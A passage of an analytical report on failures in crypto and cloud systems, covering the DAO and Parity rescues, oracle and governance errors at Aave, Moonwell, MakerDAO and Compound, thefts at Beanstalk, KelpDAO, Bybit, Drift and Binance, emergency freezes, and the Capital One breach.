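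Ethereum Classic made "code is law" one of its principles, meaning that nobody should reverse what the code has done. The American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig had made the phrase famous in his 1999 book *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace*, where he used it to mean that software constrains people's behaviour online much as law does. He concluded that the public should take an interest in who writes the software and what values it contains. Ethereum Classic's claim is stronger, and courts have since had to consider its legal force.

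Even this principle requires human judgment. Ethereum Classic allows forks that repair vulnerabilities in the underlying system, so someone has to decide whether a flaw is in the system or in a contract running on it. In The DAO's case, the flaw was clearly in the contract, since Ethereum itself had worked as designed.

### The Parity wallets

Parity Technologies made a popular multisig wallet, which companies used so that no employee could move funds alone. In July 2017, thieves exploited a programming mistake to steal 150,000 ether, worth just over $30 million, from these wallets. The Register's *$30 million below Parity* (2017) reports that white-hat hackers moved another 377,000 ether out of the thieves' reach.

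Parity deployed a new version on 20 July. Each customer's wallet relied on a shared contract, known as a library, for most of its functions, so that the same code did not have to be stored many times. Proskauer, a law firm, explains that Parity omitted a set-up step that would have given the library an owner. On 6 November a user called devops199 carried out that step, became the owner and used the owner's power to delete the library. The wallets that relied on it could no longer send money. Requiring several signatures did not help, because the deletion did not go through the wallets or need their key holders' approval.

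Parity counted 587 affected wallets holding 513,774.16 ether in its post-mortem, which Sophos quotes. Vice reports that this count lowered the estimated loss from just under $300 million to about $150 million. The user gained none of the ether and wrote "I accidentally killed it", according to Finance Magnates' *Parity*. Like the people responsible for The DAO, Parity had a warning and misjudged how much it mattered. It had received a recommendation in August to change the relevant code, but took it for an enhancement and left it for a future update.

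### The rescue that did not happen

In 2018 the developer Afri Schoedon published *EIP-999*, a proposal to change Ethereum by restoring the deleted library in a form that nobody could claim or delete. Nick Johnson, another developer, favoured helping people recover funds if the cost was low, the ownership clear and the money definitely stuck. He said in CoinDesk's *The New Last-Ditch Effort to Unfreeze a $260 Million Ethereum Fortune* that the Parity wallets met all three conditions. The rescue also would not have taken ether from anyone, not even a thief.

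One opponent in the *EIP-999* discussion argued that case-by-case rescues would let some group pick winners and losers, which would invite bribery and manipulation. Many people had lost ether through mistakes, and few of them had Parity's resources for lobbying. Brave New Coin reported that others feared another split, or that people would take less care if they expected a rescue. This last worry resembles Kydland and Prescott's argument about building on a flood plain.

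An informal online vote went against the proposal. Bitcoin Magazine counted 330 votes against (52%), 300 in favour and 9 indifferent. Crowdfund Insider's *Ethereum Votes "No" to Rectifying Junior Developer Error that Froze $360 Million* gave 55% against, 39.4% in favour and 5.6% neutral for the same 639 votes. The figures probably differ because the official result weighted votes by the voters' funds. Schoedon did not endorse the vote, and some people called it fraudulent. Parity's founders apologised and said they did not intend to fork Ethereum, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Gavin Wood Says Parity Will Not Fork Ethereum to Restore Frozen Funds*.

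The Parity wallets' owners had at least as good a claim to a rescue as The DAO's investors under Johnson's conditions. They were identifiable, and the rescue would have restored some code without moving any money. But the DAO fork dealt with about 12 million ether, over 20 times as much as the Parity rescue would have. The DAO had held 16% of all ether, while the Parity wallets held less than 1%. Many people with influence over Ethereum had money in The DAO, a thief was waiting to collect, and the time limit forced a decision. By 2018 people had also seen a fork divide the network. Two cases cannot show which of these differences mattered most, but they show that an override was possible and that a good claim was not enough to secure one. Someone choosing a wallet in 2017 could not have learned from Ethereum's code whether a rescue would be available. Some later projects specified from the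 start who could freeze funds.

A newer proposal, *EIP-XXXX* (not yet numbered), would replace this politics with a general rule. Ethereum would restore any shared library that an unauthorised person had deleted through a flaw in the library's access controls. One route to approval would need consent from the owners of at least half the affected ether, with less than 10% opposed. The community would debate the conditions once, and software would then apply them without a vote on each case.

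Such a rule would make the override itself an executable policy. The proposal excludes thefts like the one from The DAO, so its conditions are in effect fitted to a known failure. The next serious failure may well be different, and people would then have to decide again whether to make an exception. The proposal calls for an answer soon because planned changes to Ethereum's storage could make restoration harder, and a later change could remove the dormant wallets altogether. One respondent predicts that developers will ignore the proposal for fear of setting a precedent.

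Looking back in 2026, Sirer thinks The DAO forced the industry to mature. Before it, developers wrote code quickly and trusted their intuition. Afterwards, independent audits became standard, and researchers began to apply formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check code against a written specification of its intended behaviour. The DAO's developers had not written one. Sirer now wants to see another DAO on Ethereum, although he expects AI systems to find vulnerabilities faster than people can fix them. He also writes that technology "only cares about code" and not about social consensus. That fairly describes how the ether was lost, but investors got it back through social consensus, in a fork that Sirer himself celebrated.

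## Case reports: wrong prices, wrong settings and delayed repairs

The DAO and the Parity wallets had flaws that let an outsider move or freeze other people's money. Lending contracts have also cost users millions of dollars while running exactly as configured, without a break-in. In March 2026, liquidators took about $27 million of collateral from borrowers on Aave after an automated update priced the collateral too low. A month earlier, another lender, Moonwell, had priced a token worth about $2,200 at $1.12, and its own rules required a five-day wait before the correction.

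### Aave's price cap

The collateral at Aave was wstETH, a token that represents ether earning rewards for helping to run Ethereum. As rewards build up, each wstETH exchanges for slowly increasing amounts of stETH, a related token worth about one ether. Anyone who could push the reported exchange rate up could borrow more than their collateral was worth, so Aave caps the rate it accepts. Chaos Labs, a company that managed risk for Aave, set out the formula in *Dynamic Calibration of CAPO Parameters via Risk Oracles* (2025). In words, it is:

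cap = stored rate + growth allowed per second × seconds since the stored rate's date

If the market rate is above the cap, Aave uses the cap instead.

The cap protects less as the stored rate gets older. The formula allowed wstETH to grow by 9.68% a year, but it grew by about 3%, so the gap widened until an attacker could have inflated the rate by as much as 9% before reaching the cap. Chaos Labs therefore proposed having software refresh the settings regularly. Aave's token holders agreed, and the *Risk Agents maintenance proposal* put the software into service on 10 March 2026, to run "without requiring manual governance intervention". Aave calls such a program a risk agent, but this one calculated settings with a statistical algorithm and had none of the discretion of the AI agents described earlier. As a precaution, the stored rate could rise by at most 3% every three days.

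The program sent its first update about two hours later. The update took effect with no manual review, according to Rekt's *Aave*. The stored rate was 1.1572, and nobody had changed it for over a year. The program's target was 1.2282, the true rate seven days before, but the 3% limit allowed only 1.1919. The date had no such limit and moved to seven days before, as planned. The formula therefore treated 1.1919 as the rate from a week earlier and added one week of growth.

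| | Stored rate | Time allowed for growth | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 1.1572 | Over a year | At least 1.269 |
| Intended | 1.2282 | 7 days | About 1.230 |
| Actual | 1.1919 | 7 days | About 1.194 |

The first two caps are based on growth of 9.68% a year, and the third comes from Chaos Labs' *Post-Mortem* on Aave's governance forum. The market rate was about 1.228, so Aave was now undervaluing wstETH by about 2.85%.

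That was enough to liquidate people who had borrowed close to their limit. In an invented example, a borrower had deposited 100 wstETH and owed 115 ether, with a liquidation threshold of 95%. At the market rate the collateral was worth 122.8 ether, and the health factor was 122.8 × 0.95 ÷ 115, or 1.014. At the capped rate the collateral counted as 119.4 ether and the health factor fell to 0.986, below the 1 at which the loan could be liquidated. A borrower who owed 110 ether would have stayed above 1 and lost nothing. Aave allows such thin margins in E-Mode, a setting for loans whose collateral and debt normally rise and fall together.

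In *wstETH Chaos Labs Risk Oracle Failure*, LlamaRisk (2026), another of Aave's risk advisers, counted 47 liquidations within two minutes. They took about 10,938 wstETH from 34 accounts. LlamaRisk estimated that the borrowers lost only $1.03 million, because the liquidations also cancelled debt worth most of the collateral taken. About three-quarters of the loss came from liquidators receiving too much wstETH for each ether they repaid, and the rest was the liquidators' usual bonus. Aave had no bad debt, meaning loans worth more than their collateral.

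People corrected the price 4 hours and 8 minutes after the update, but even an override within five minutes would have come too late to prevent these liquidations. TokenLogic (2026), which also works for Aave's DAO, proposed in *wstETH CAPO Oracle Incident User Reimbursement* that the DAO repay the borrowers in full, about 513 ether. Money recovered from others who had profited reduced the DAO's share to about 317 ether.

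Two sensible safeguards combined to cause this loss. The cap protected Aave from a falsely high price, and the 3% limit protected it from a sudden bad change to the cap. Without the limit, the update would have produced a cap of about 1.230, just above the market rate. The limit did harm because it restricted only one of two numbers that had to change together. If the contract had rejected the whole update, the old, loose cap would have stayed in place and nobody would have lost collateral. Even the looser limit that Chaos Labs originally suggested, 5% every 14 days, would have allowed a stored rate of only 1.215 and left the cap below the market rate.

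### The dispute over automated updates

Chaos Labs first wrote that the incident "did not reflect a flaw" in the design of the cap or of its own program, and blamed a misaligned configuration. One forum member asked how a legitimate output of the system could not be a design problem. LlamaRisk replied in the same *Post-Mortem* thread that the 3% limit was a known, fixed property of the contract, so the program should have accounted for it.

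Chaos Labs then accepted responsibility for the update, but called the failure a narrow edge case that arose only because the stored rate was so old. Routine tests missed the problem because the wstETH rate normally changes by less than 0.1% a week, whereas this update needed a rise of 6.1%. But Aave had adopted the program because stored rates were going out of date, so an old rate was the most predictable starting point for its first update.

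The founder of Chaos Labs said that its oracles had delivered over 1,200 updates with no incidents, according to Protos' *Oracle error adds to turmoil at DeFi giant Aave*. That record is weak evidence of how the first update from a new program will perform. Two weeks earlier, LlamaRisk had reported that another Chaos Labs program lowered an interest-rate setting under stress, when its published specification called for an increase, and left the setting below its stated minimum for over 125 hours.

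LlamaRisk argued that anyone could have caught the error by testing the update on a copy of the blockchain or by comparing the new cap with the current rate. Chaos Labs agreed to add such a comparison. LlamaRisk also asked for the power to co-sign updates, because outsiders could see the updates the program sent but not its code. LlamaRisk stood to gain influence from co-signing, and in 2025 it had supported the automation partly because frequent manual updates were a burden. Requiring a person to sign every update would bring back some of that work, while an automatic comparison would not.

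Another suggestion was to pause liquidations whenever the capped price dropped abnormally. Chaos Labs objected that the cap sometimes has to be below the reported rate to reject a manipulated one. A contract that has only the cap and the reported rate cannot determine which is wrong.

Forum members also argued about who should pay. One member supported repaying the borrowers but warned that service providers would have no financial reason to test carefully if the DAO always covered their mistakes. This member wanted the provider responsible to commit to repaying the DAO.

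### A missing multiplication at Moonwell

Moonwell made a simpler mistake in pricing a token it accepts, cbETH, which the exchange Coinbase issues for staked ether. The token's dollar price is its rate in ether, about 1.12, multiplied by the dollar price of ether. A change that took effect on 15 February 2026 left out the multiplication. According to Moonwell's post-mortem, quoted in Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude*, the oracle therefore reported about $1.12 instead of roughly $2,200.

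Suppose a borrower had deposited one cbETH and owed $1,000. The collateral was worth more than twice the debt, so the loan was safe. But at the false price, a liquidator could repay about a dollar and take the whole token, leaving about $999 of unsecured debt. This is why Moonwell ended up with $1.78 million of bad debt while Aave had none. Liquidators took 1,096 cbETH in total. In its recovery plan, Moonwell put the net losses of about 181 borrowers at $2.68 million, according to MEXC's *Moonwell Proposes $2.68M Recovery Plan After cbETH Liquidation Incident Harms 181 Borrowers* (2026). Moonwell offered them about $310,000 immediately and the rest over 12 months out of future revenue.

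Rekt's *Moonwell* reports that Moonwell's staff cut the borrowing limit four minutes after the change took effect. This restricted new loans but did not protect existing borrowers, whose liquidation depended on the price. Correcting the price required a vote and a timelock, which together took five days and, according to the post-mortem, "could not be bypassed". During that time, the staff could not stop the liquidations, even though they knew the price was wrong.

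The incident attracted attention because the code change listed Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, as co-author alongside a Moonwell developer. An OECD incident monitor recorded it as *AI-Generated Code Error Causes $1.78M Loss in DeFi Protocol Moonwell* (2026). But a co-author label doesn't show whether the model or the developer left out the multiplication, or how carefully anyone read the code. A security auditor who had first blamed Claude later softened his criticism, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration*. He said that even senior developers could have made the same mistake, and he faulted Moonwell for not testing rigorously enough.

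Mikko Ohtamaa of the firm Trading Strategy made a similar point to the auditor's, saying that automated tests catch such errors whoever writes the code, but that Moonwell had no test for whether the price was sensible. Moonwell had also suffered two other pricing failures, in October and November 2025, which together left $5.4 million of bad debt. A single incident cannot show whether models make these mistakes more often than people do.

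### Auctions without bidders at MakerDAO

The contracts at Aave and Moonwell acted on false prices. In March 2020, the lender MakerDAO liquidated loans because prices really had collapsed, but its auction settings were unsuitable for a crash.

MakerDAO's borrowers deposited ether and received Dai, a token meant to stay worth one dollar. If the ether lost too much value, the contract auctioned it for Dai. Suppose a borrower owed 100 Dai against ether worth $130. Competing bids should recover the 100 Dai and leave the borrower some ether, but if the only bidder offers almost nothing, the borrower loses all the ether and the lender is still short by nearly 100 Dai.

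This happened many times on 12 and 13 March. Ether lost over half its value within 36 hours, and so many people tried to make transactions that Ethereum became slow and expensive. In *The Market Collapse of March 12-13, 2020* (2020), MakerDAO counted 4,447 auctions but only about four active keepers, as bidders using automated programs are known. One keeper's program had technical problems, another keeper ran out of Dai, and the other two bid barely above zero. Many borrowers who tried to add collateral could not get their transactions through in time.

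CoinDesk's *For DeFi's Sake, Maker Should Take Blame for Black Thursday Losses*, an opinion article, cites an analysis in which bidders got the ether for practically nothing in 1,462 of 3,994 liquidations (37%). A near-zero bid won if nobody beat it within ten minutes. Angry borrowers asked why MakerDAO had shortened the period from three days. On 12 March a rival bidder could need more than ten minutes to obtain Dai or get a transaction accepted, though that might be plenty of time on a normal day.

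It is less clear whether late oracle prices made things worse. The Block's *MakerDAO won't compensate Vaults affected by liquidations during the March market crash* (2020) names them as a cause of the auctions. MakerDAO argued that the delays helped by giving borrowers more time to add collateral and keepers more time to find Dai.

MakerDAO's token holders quickly voted to change the auction settings. They also bore the shortfall of about 5.4 million Dai, because the contracts automatically created and sold new MakerDAO tokens to cover it, which diluted their holdings. This mechanism worked as intended and restored the money behind Dai, but it gave nothing to the borrowers, and in September 2020 MakerDAO decided not to compensate them.

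### Compound's mistaken payments

Compound, another lender, rewarded its users with a token called COMP. On 29 September 2021 it adopted Proposal 62, which token holders had approved by 729,781 votes to none. The change let Compound set separate reward rates for lenders and borrowers, but it contained a bug that allowed some users to claim far more COMP than they had earned. Blockworks reported the loss in *Leading DeFi Protocol Compound Leaked Over $100 Million in Rewards*.

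Compound required a review, a vote and a timelock for every change, including repairs. According to its newsletter of 14 October, Compound (2021), a developer submitted Proposal 63 within hours of the discovery, which would have temporarily switched off all COMP rewards. The developer cancelled it on 6 October, after the vote. Proposal 64 repaired the bug on 8 October, nine days after the faulty change took effect.

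By mid-October users had returned about 163,000 wrongly claimed COMP, and roughly 200,000 were still outstanding. Compound could do little more than ask users to return the rest. A further proposal would record what each user owed, but nothing in the contract would collect it.

The delay had some benefit. Proposal 63 would have made every attempt to claim COMP fail, breaking several outside services that relied on those claims. Proposal 64 avoided this. If the developer had been able to switch off rewards within the hour, far less COMP would have leaked, but those services would have stopped working without warning.

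### Whether to shorten the delay

The same delays can protect users from a hostile change, as they did at Moonwell in March 2026. Someone spent about $1,800 on voting tokens and pushed a proposal past the minimum turnout in 11 minutes. The proposal would have handed over control of contracts holding about $1.08 million on another network, according to The Block's *DeFi lender Moonwell faces governance attack* (2026). Voting stayed open for days, so other token holders had time to oppose the proposal, and most of the votes were soon against it.

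But a delay works only if someone examines the change while it is pending. Compound's faulty proposal went through the full procedure with no votes against it, and Moonwell's pricing change also passed through governance. In both cases the delay failed to stop the error and then held up its repair. Aave's stewards, by contrast, could change some settings without a full vote, so they repaired the price in about four hours, but the faulty update had also taken effect without a vote.

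A lender can reduce this conflict by allowing quick restrictions on activity but keeping all other changes slow. Aave's stewards immediately cut the limit on borrowing wstETH to one token, and ACI and Chaos Labs (2026) later asked token holders to restore it in *Re-enable wstETH Borrow Caps on Ethereum Core and Prime*. After Compound's bug, the newsletter Tally discussed giving a small group emergency powers to bypass the usual vote, or shortening the delay for urgent proposals in exchange for a higher approval threshold. Users would have to trust the group, and urgent proposals would still take some time.

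For Moonwell, the most useful emergency power would have been the ability to pause liquidations without changing prices. It might have saved most of the collateral, and whoever held it could not have taken users' money directly. But it would be dangerous in a real crash. If MakerDAO had paused liquidations while ether lost half its value, many more loans could have ended up larger than their collateral. A pause also would not have saved Aave's borrowers unless someone had triggered it within two minutes.

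## Case reports: captured votes, stolen keys and misled signers

Compound had no quick way to stop its mistaken payments in 2021. Beanstalk, an Ethereum project that issued a token meant to stay near one dollar, had an emergency procedure, which an attacker used on 17 April 2022 to empty the project's contracts. In several of the largest crypto thefts since then, the thieves also left the code unchanged and gained control of inputs the contracts acted on, such as a vote, a signature or an outside report.

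### Borrowed and purchased majorities

Beanstalk gave people votes in proportion to the value of the tokens they deposited. Proposals normally needed several days of voting, but two-thirds of the votes could enact one a day after it was posted. The attacker posted two proposals, one of which appeared to be a donation to Ukraine, and waited a day.

The attacker then borrowed about $1 billion in flash loans. Lenders don't ask for collateral on a flash loan because the ledger cancels the whole transaction unless the borrower repays the loan within it. In one transaction, the attacker deposited the borrowed money, gained more than two-thirds of the votes, enacted the theft and repaid the lenders. The damage was estimated at about $182 million, and the attacker kept less than half of that.

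Beanstalk's contract counted the votes correctly, but it could not detect that the holder of the tokens would return them seconds later. A contract can prevent this kind of attack by counting only tokens that voters held at some earlier time, because a flash loan begins and ends within a single transaction. A timelock after the vote would also have helped. Beanstalk's one-day wait came before the vote, when the proposals had no visible support and people had little reason to study them.

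Compound already based votes on the tokens held at an earlier date, but this doesn't stop anyone from buying tokens and keeping them. In July 2024 a group called the Golden Boys, led by a trader known as Humpy, proposed moving 499,000 COMP, worth about $24 million, from Compound's treasury into an investment product the group had created. Two earlier attempts had failed, but the third passed by 682,191 votes to 633,636. Only 10 million COMP exist, so holders of about 7% of the tokens were enough to pass it.

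Critics, including a security adviser to Compound, called this a governance attack. The group said it wanted idle COMP to earn a return. Buying tokens is an ordinary way to get votes at Compound, so the ledger contained nothing the code could have used to tell an attack from a successful campaign. Whether this was an attack depends on what the group meant to do with the money, and perhaps on what the holders who didn't vote would have wanted. Compound's timelock left two days before the transfer, and in that time the group agreed to cancel it in return for a plan to share some of Compound's revenue with COMP holders.

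### KelpDAO's single verifier

On 18 April 2026, thieves took tokens worth $292 million from KelpDAO. KelpDAO issues rsETH, a token that represents ether earning rewards, and uses a bridge to let holders move it between blockchains. When someone locks rsETH on one blockchain, the bridge's contract on another releases the same amount. That contract relies on an outside report that the tokens were locked, much as a lending contract relies on its oracle.

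KelpDAO's bridge used a messaging system called LayerZero, in which services called verifiers watch one blockchain and sign statements about it for contracts on another. Each application chooses how many verifiers have to agree. KelpDAO required only one, which LayerZero Labs ran.

LayerZero's *KelpDAO Incident Report* (2026) describes how attackers took control of two servers that supplied this verifier with data from other blockchains. They also flooded outside servers with traffic, so the verifier could use only the two compromised ones. These sent it a false record of 116,500 rsETH leaving the Unichain blockchain, while sending correct data to LayerZero's monitoring tools. The verifier signed a statement based on the false record, and the contract on Ethereum released the tokens.

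| Part of the system | Its job | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| KelpDAO's setting | Fix how many verifiers must agree | It required one, so no other verifier could object |
| Data servers | Report events on other blockchains | Two gave false reports and the others were offline |
| Signing keys | Show that a statement came from the verifier | Nobody stole them |
| Contract on Ethereum | Check the signature | It correctly found the signature valid |

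The security firm OpenZeppelin says the contracts "performed exactly as written". It argues that a code audit would not have found the problem, because audits seldom cover how an application sets up outside services. OpenZeppelin sells the continuous reviews it recommends as a remedy, but LayerZero's own account supports OpenZeppelin's diagnosis. The signature proved who had made the statement but not that it was true. A second verifier would have stopped the theft only if it got its information elsewhere, since one that relied on the same two servers would also have signed.

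The attackers had got in by tricking a LayerZero developer and stealing session keys, the temporary credentials that keep someone logged in. LayerZero required a second proof of identity at login, but it didn't check the device again when someone used the session later. LayerZero's *KelpDAO Incident Statement* (2026), published the day after the theft, credited least privilege with keeping the attackers out of the verifier itself. That helped little, because the verifier trusted the servers the attackers controlled. The developers' credentials also gave them powers on those servers equivalent to an administrator's. LayerZero has since removed those powers.

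The loss spread to Aave, whose contracts also worked as designed. OpenZeppelin reports that the thieves deposited 89,567 of the stolen rsETH there and borrowed about $190 million in ether against it. Under Aave's rules, the rsETH was still valid collateral, even though the theft had removed its backing. Estimates of Aave's bad debt ranged from $123 million to $230 million.

LayerZero first blamed KelpDAO for ignoring its advice to use several verifiers. KelpDAO replied that a single verifier was the default in LayerZero's own documentation. It also said that the two teams had been in contact since January 2024 and that LayerZero had never specifically recommended a change, Unchained reported. About 47% of applications on LayerZero had a similar setting, according to Dune data cited by ForkLog. The setting was evidently common, so it is hard to put the whole blame on KelpDAO.

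The Block's *LayerZero issues public apology for Kelp DAO exploit response* reports that LayerZero later apologised and accepted that it should not have let its verifier act alone for high-value transactions. LayerZero's incident report adds that KelpDAO had once required two verifiers and then cut the number to one. This conflicts with OpenZeppelin's account, in which KelpDAO chose the setting at the start and never revisited it. LayerZero has an interest in which account is believed, but such settings are recorded on a public ledger, where others can check them.

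LayerZero's verifier no longer signs for any application that relies on it alone, and it needs several independent data sources to agree. The contracts haven't changed, so an application could still choose a single verifier run by another company, and the contracts would enforce that choice.

### Signers who could not see what they were approving

A multisig wallet is meant to prevent theft by requiring several people to approve each transaction. The exchange Bybit used one as a "cold" wallet, with its keys kept offline, but thieves took about $1.46 billion from it on 21 February 2025. TRM Labs' *North Korea Stole 76% of All Crypto Hack Value in 2026* attributes the loss to a compromised signing interface, the software from the company Safe that the signers used to review transactions.

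Bybit's signers thought they were approving a routine transfer between the exchange's own wallets because their interface displayed one, but the transaction they signed gave the thieves control of one of those wallets. The devices holding their keys showed the real transaction only as technical data that was hard to interpret. The multisig worked as programmed, since each signer had approved the transaction. Adding signers would not have helped much if they had all used the same interface, just as a second verifier reading from the same servers would not have protected KelpDAO.

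Drift, a trading and lending platform on the Solana blockchain, lost about $285 million in an attack on 1 April 2026. Any two of the five members of its Security Council could authorise administrative changes. BlockSec's *Weekly Web3 Security Incident Roundup* (2026) explains that the attackers got two members to sign transactions by misrepresenting what the transactions did. As at Bybit, the signers' keys never leaked, according to the research firm Four Pillars.

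An ordinary Solana transaction expires soon after signing, but these used a feature meant for delayed submission, which kept the approvals valid indefinitely. On 27 March Drift replaced a council member for unrelated reasons, which happened to cancel the approvals the attackers had collected. Within three days the attackers had obtained enough new ones. Drift's signers therefore fell for the deception twice, which suggests that the problem was how they reviewed transactions rather than one person's mistake.

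The attackers used the approvals to make themselves Drift's administrator. They got the platform to accept a token of their own making as collateral at an inflated price, raised the withdrawal limits, and took out real assets in 31 withdrawals over about 12 minutes. The signers had approved only a change of administrator, but an administrator could do all the rest without further approval. To judge the request properly, the signers needed to know that it would give a stranger control of Drift and would never expire.

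With a timelock, someone could have noticed the pending change of administrator and stopped it, although the requests would have been no clearer. Drift had removed its timelock only a few days earlier, when it moved to the two-of-five arrangement, according to the security firm Halborn. BlockSec recommends restoring a delay for powerful operations, requiring more signatures, and making approvals expire or allowing signers to revoke them.

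Bybit and Drift are unusually direct evidence about case-by-case approval. In both cases, people authorised the theft even though they had far more at stake than someone approving an AI agent's command. Endless prompts can also tire signers, but even an alert signer will make the wrong decision if the screen describes a different transaction or leaves out its main effect. However, these are two failures among an unknown number of approvals, and post-mortems rarely record the requests that signers refused.

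Removing people from the signing process doesn't solve the problem either. On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance, whose systems signed withdrawals automatically so customers could get their money quickly. According to *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened* (Donnelly, 2026), Binance's own systems signed whatever the attackers wrote, so nobody had to steal its keys. The main wallet had processed more than 31 million transactions, far too many for people to approve one by one.

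Binance also had a separate account that released money only on that wallet's instructions. Once the thieves controlled the wallet, the account sent them 823 million USDC, a dollar token. The account followed its rule exactly, but the rule protected the money only as long as the wallet was secure.

A person could still have reviewed the few withdrawals that were far larger than usual. That would have required a rule to flag them and a way to show the reviewer where the money was going. It would also have delayed some legitimate customers.

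### Freezing stolen money

A mistaken approval need not be final if someone can stop the money before the thief moves it out of reach. After a theft from a bridge in October 2022, the head of Binance announced that the company had asked all the validators of its associated blockchain, the operators who process its transactions, to suspend the network (Fortune, 2022). A suspension stops everyone's payments along with the thief's.

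Validators of the Sui blockchain used a narrower method on 22 May 2025, after a thief exploited a coding error to take about $223 million from Cetus, an exchange on Sui. Within hours, enough validators were ignoring transactions from the thief's addresses to freeze about $162 million. The thief had already moved most of the rest to Ethereum. Sui's validators only had to check which address had sent a transaction, so they avoided the problem that defeated the soft fork proposed for The DAO.

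Ignoring the thief did not return the money to its owners, so the validators voted on a change to Sui's software that would move it without the thief's signature. About 90% of the voting power supported the change. The frozen money went to a multisig with keys held by Cetus, the Sui Foundation and a security firm. Validators vote in proportion to the tokens they and their backers have staked, so most individual users had no direct say.

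On Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum, a much smaller group can act, because nine of the twelve members of its Security Council can change its core contracts immediately. Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) announced that the council had frozen 30,766 ether from the KelpDAO theft. The council briefly replaced one contract with a version that could send a transaction in the thief's name, moved the ether to an address the thief did not control, and restored the original contract. The Defiant's *Arbitrum Freezes 30,766 ETH Linked to KelpDAO Exploit* valued the ether at over $71 million and reported that law enforcement had supplied information about the thief's identity.

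Companies that issue dollar tokens can act faster because they don't have to consult anyone. After the Binance theft, Tether and Circle froze about $1.8 billion of the tokens they had issued, according to Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026).

| Theft | Who froze money | Time taken | Amount frozen | Amount stolen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cetus, May 2025 | Sui's validators | Hours | About $162 million | About $223 million |
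| KelpDAO, April 2026 | Arbitrum's Security Council | About 58 hours | About $71 million | $292 million |
| Binance, October 2026 | Tether and Circle | 37 and 40 minutes after the main withdrawal | About $1.8 billion | About $6.3 billion |

Whether a freeze worked depended less on speed than on where the thief kept the money. The KelpDAO freeze took more than two days and still worked, because the ether was still on Arbitrum. In the Binance case, Donnelly counts $2.84 billion frozen in total and $3.33 billion in assets that nobody can freeze. Those assets include bitcoin and ether held on Ethereum itself. No company or council can freeze ether there, and the 2016 hard fork needed the agreement of most of the network.

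The main objection is that anyone who can freeze a thief's money can freeze other people's too. In the comments on Arbitrum's announcement, one person agreed with the freeze but pointed out that the council had shown it could act in the name of any address, and that "the capability itself is not scoped to recovery". Another complained that the council had published no criteria for using the power and asked who was entitled to request its use.

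Supporters answered that everyone knew about the council, and that releasing the ether would require a vote of Arbitrum's token holders. Both points have some force. Arbitrum's users had more warning than Ethereum's users had in 2016. But users who know that a council can intervene still don't know when it will, and a later vote on where the money goes doesn't undo a wrongful freeze. Banks can freeze accounts too, but they have to answer to regulators and courts.

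In the KelpDAO case, token holders voted by 90.96% to release the ether to a fund for the theft's victims, but The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery* (2026) reports that a court order of 1 May restricted any transfer. People with unpaid court judgments against North Korea had claimed the ether, arguing that if North Korean hackers had stolen it, it was North Korean property. According to The Defiant, the court then allowed the vote on the transfer to proceed without deciding whether these creditors could eventually take the ether. Freezing the ether had kept it from the thieves, but had also exposed it to a claim that neither the council nor the victims had expected.

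Arbitrum's council used the power again on 30 October 2026, the day after the Binance theft. It froze 8,425 ether and about 74.6 million ARB, the token used to vote in Arbitrum's DAO, according to Basis Desk's *Arbitrum Council Freezes Binance Exploit Funds* (2026). CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026) reports that a proposal to return everything to Binance had 160.6 million votes in favour, above the threshold of 150 million. Without the freeze, the thief could have held almost half the votes needed to reach that threshold.

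## Case reports: cloud permissions and the systems that check them

Like Binance's separate account, a cloud service acts on any request that comes with the right authority. Its IAM system cannot determine whether the right person is using a permission or whether anyone meant to grant it. In 2019 an intruder used a valid permission to copy records of about 106 million people from the US bank Capital One. Cloud checks have also failed by blocking requests that customers were entitled to make.

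### Capital One's storage role

In March 2019 an outsider got past a misconfigured firewall and obtained temporary credentials for one of Capital One's roles at AWS. A role is a set of permissions that a person or program can take on temporarily, and this one's name linked it to the firewall. Neto, Madnick and colleagues report in *A Case Study of the Capital One Data Breach* that the intruder accessed more than 700 storage folders, called buckets, and copied nearly 30 GB of credit card application data. The intruder also accessed roughly 144,700 Social Security numbers and 80,000 bank account numbers, according to American Banker's *Capital One released from consent order related to 2019 data breach*. Capital One had encrypted some of the data, but the same access allowed the intruder to decrypt it.

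The role had permission to read the buckets, so AWS's permission system correctly allowed it to. A firewall might need to write its own logs to one bucket. If the role had allowed only that, the same intrusion would not have exposed any credit applications.

Neto and colleagues conclude that the bank managed identities and credentials without applying least privilege. They worked from public sources, so their account of its internal controls is partly inference. For example, they inferred from job advertisements that the bank used NIST's security framework. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, had examined the bank itself but published less technical detail. The OCC found that Capital One had moved to the cloud without effective risk assessment (*Consent Order*, 2020). It also found that the bank's internal auditors had missed numerous weaknesses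 and that its board had not acted effectively on some of those they reported. These findings do not mention the role. The bank neither admitted nor denied them, and the OCC (2020) fined it $80 million.

A reviewer could have found the problem by asking which machines were reachable from the internet, which roles those machines could use, and what each role allowed. The Cloud Security Alliance (2021), an industry body, recommends these questions but warns that answering them for thousands of machines can take weeks or longer. Software can do much of this work. Capital One had developed Cloud Custodian, a rules engine for cloud accounts, and Security Magazine argued that the bank should have used it to raise an alert. But a rules engine detects only the conditions that someone has written rules for. The OCC ordered the bank to inventory its cloud controls, test them against the inventory, and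 either repair each gap or formally accept the risk.

People could not practically have judged each request. If a service receives 2,000 requests a second and a reviewer needs five seconds for each, 10,000 reviewers must be on duty at all times. A model might be fast enough, but most of the intruder's requests would have looked ordinary on their own, since a bank's programs read stored files all day. The sequence was suspicious because a firewall's role listed and copied hundreds of buckets. A monitor that remembers earlier steps, like Schneider's, could have halted the role early.

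Capital One's logs contained this sequence, yet the bank learned of the theft only in July, from an outsider's email. Neto and colleagues criticise the lack of an alert. The OCC also faulted how the bank handled the alerts it did receive, so the bank might not have acted on another one.

### Microsoft's download link

From 2020 to 2023, Microsoft exposed internal files through a link that one of its researchers had posted on the code-sharing site GitHub. The researcher had shared the link so that others could download some AI models. It contained a shared access signature (SAS) token, which lets anyone with the link use whatever access its author chose, without logging in.

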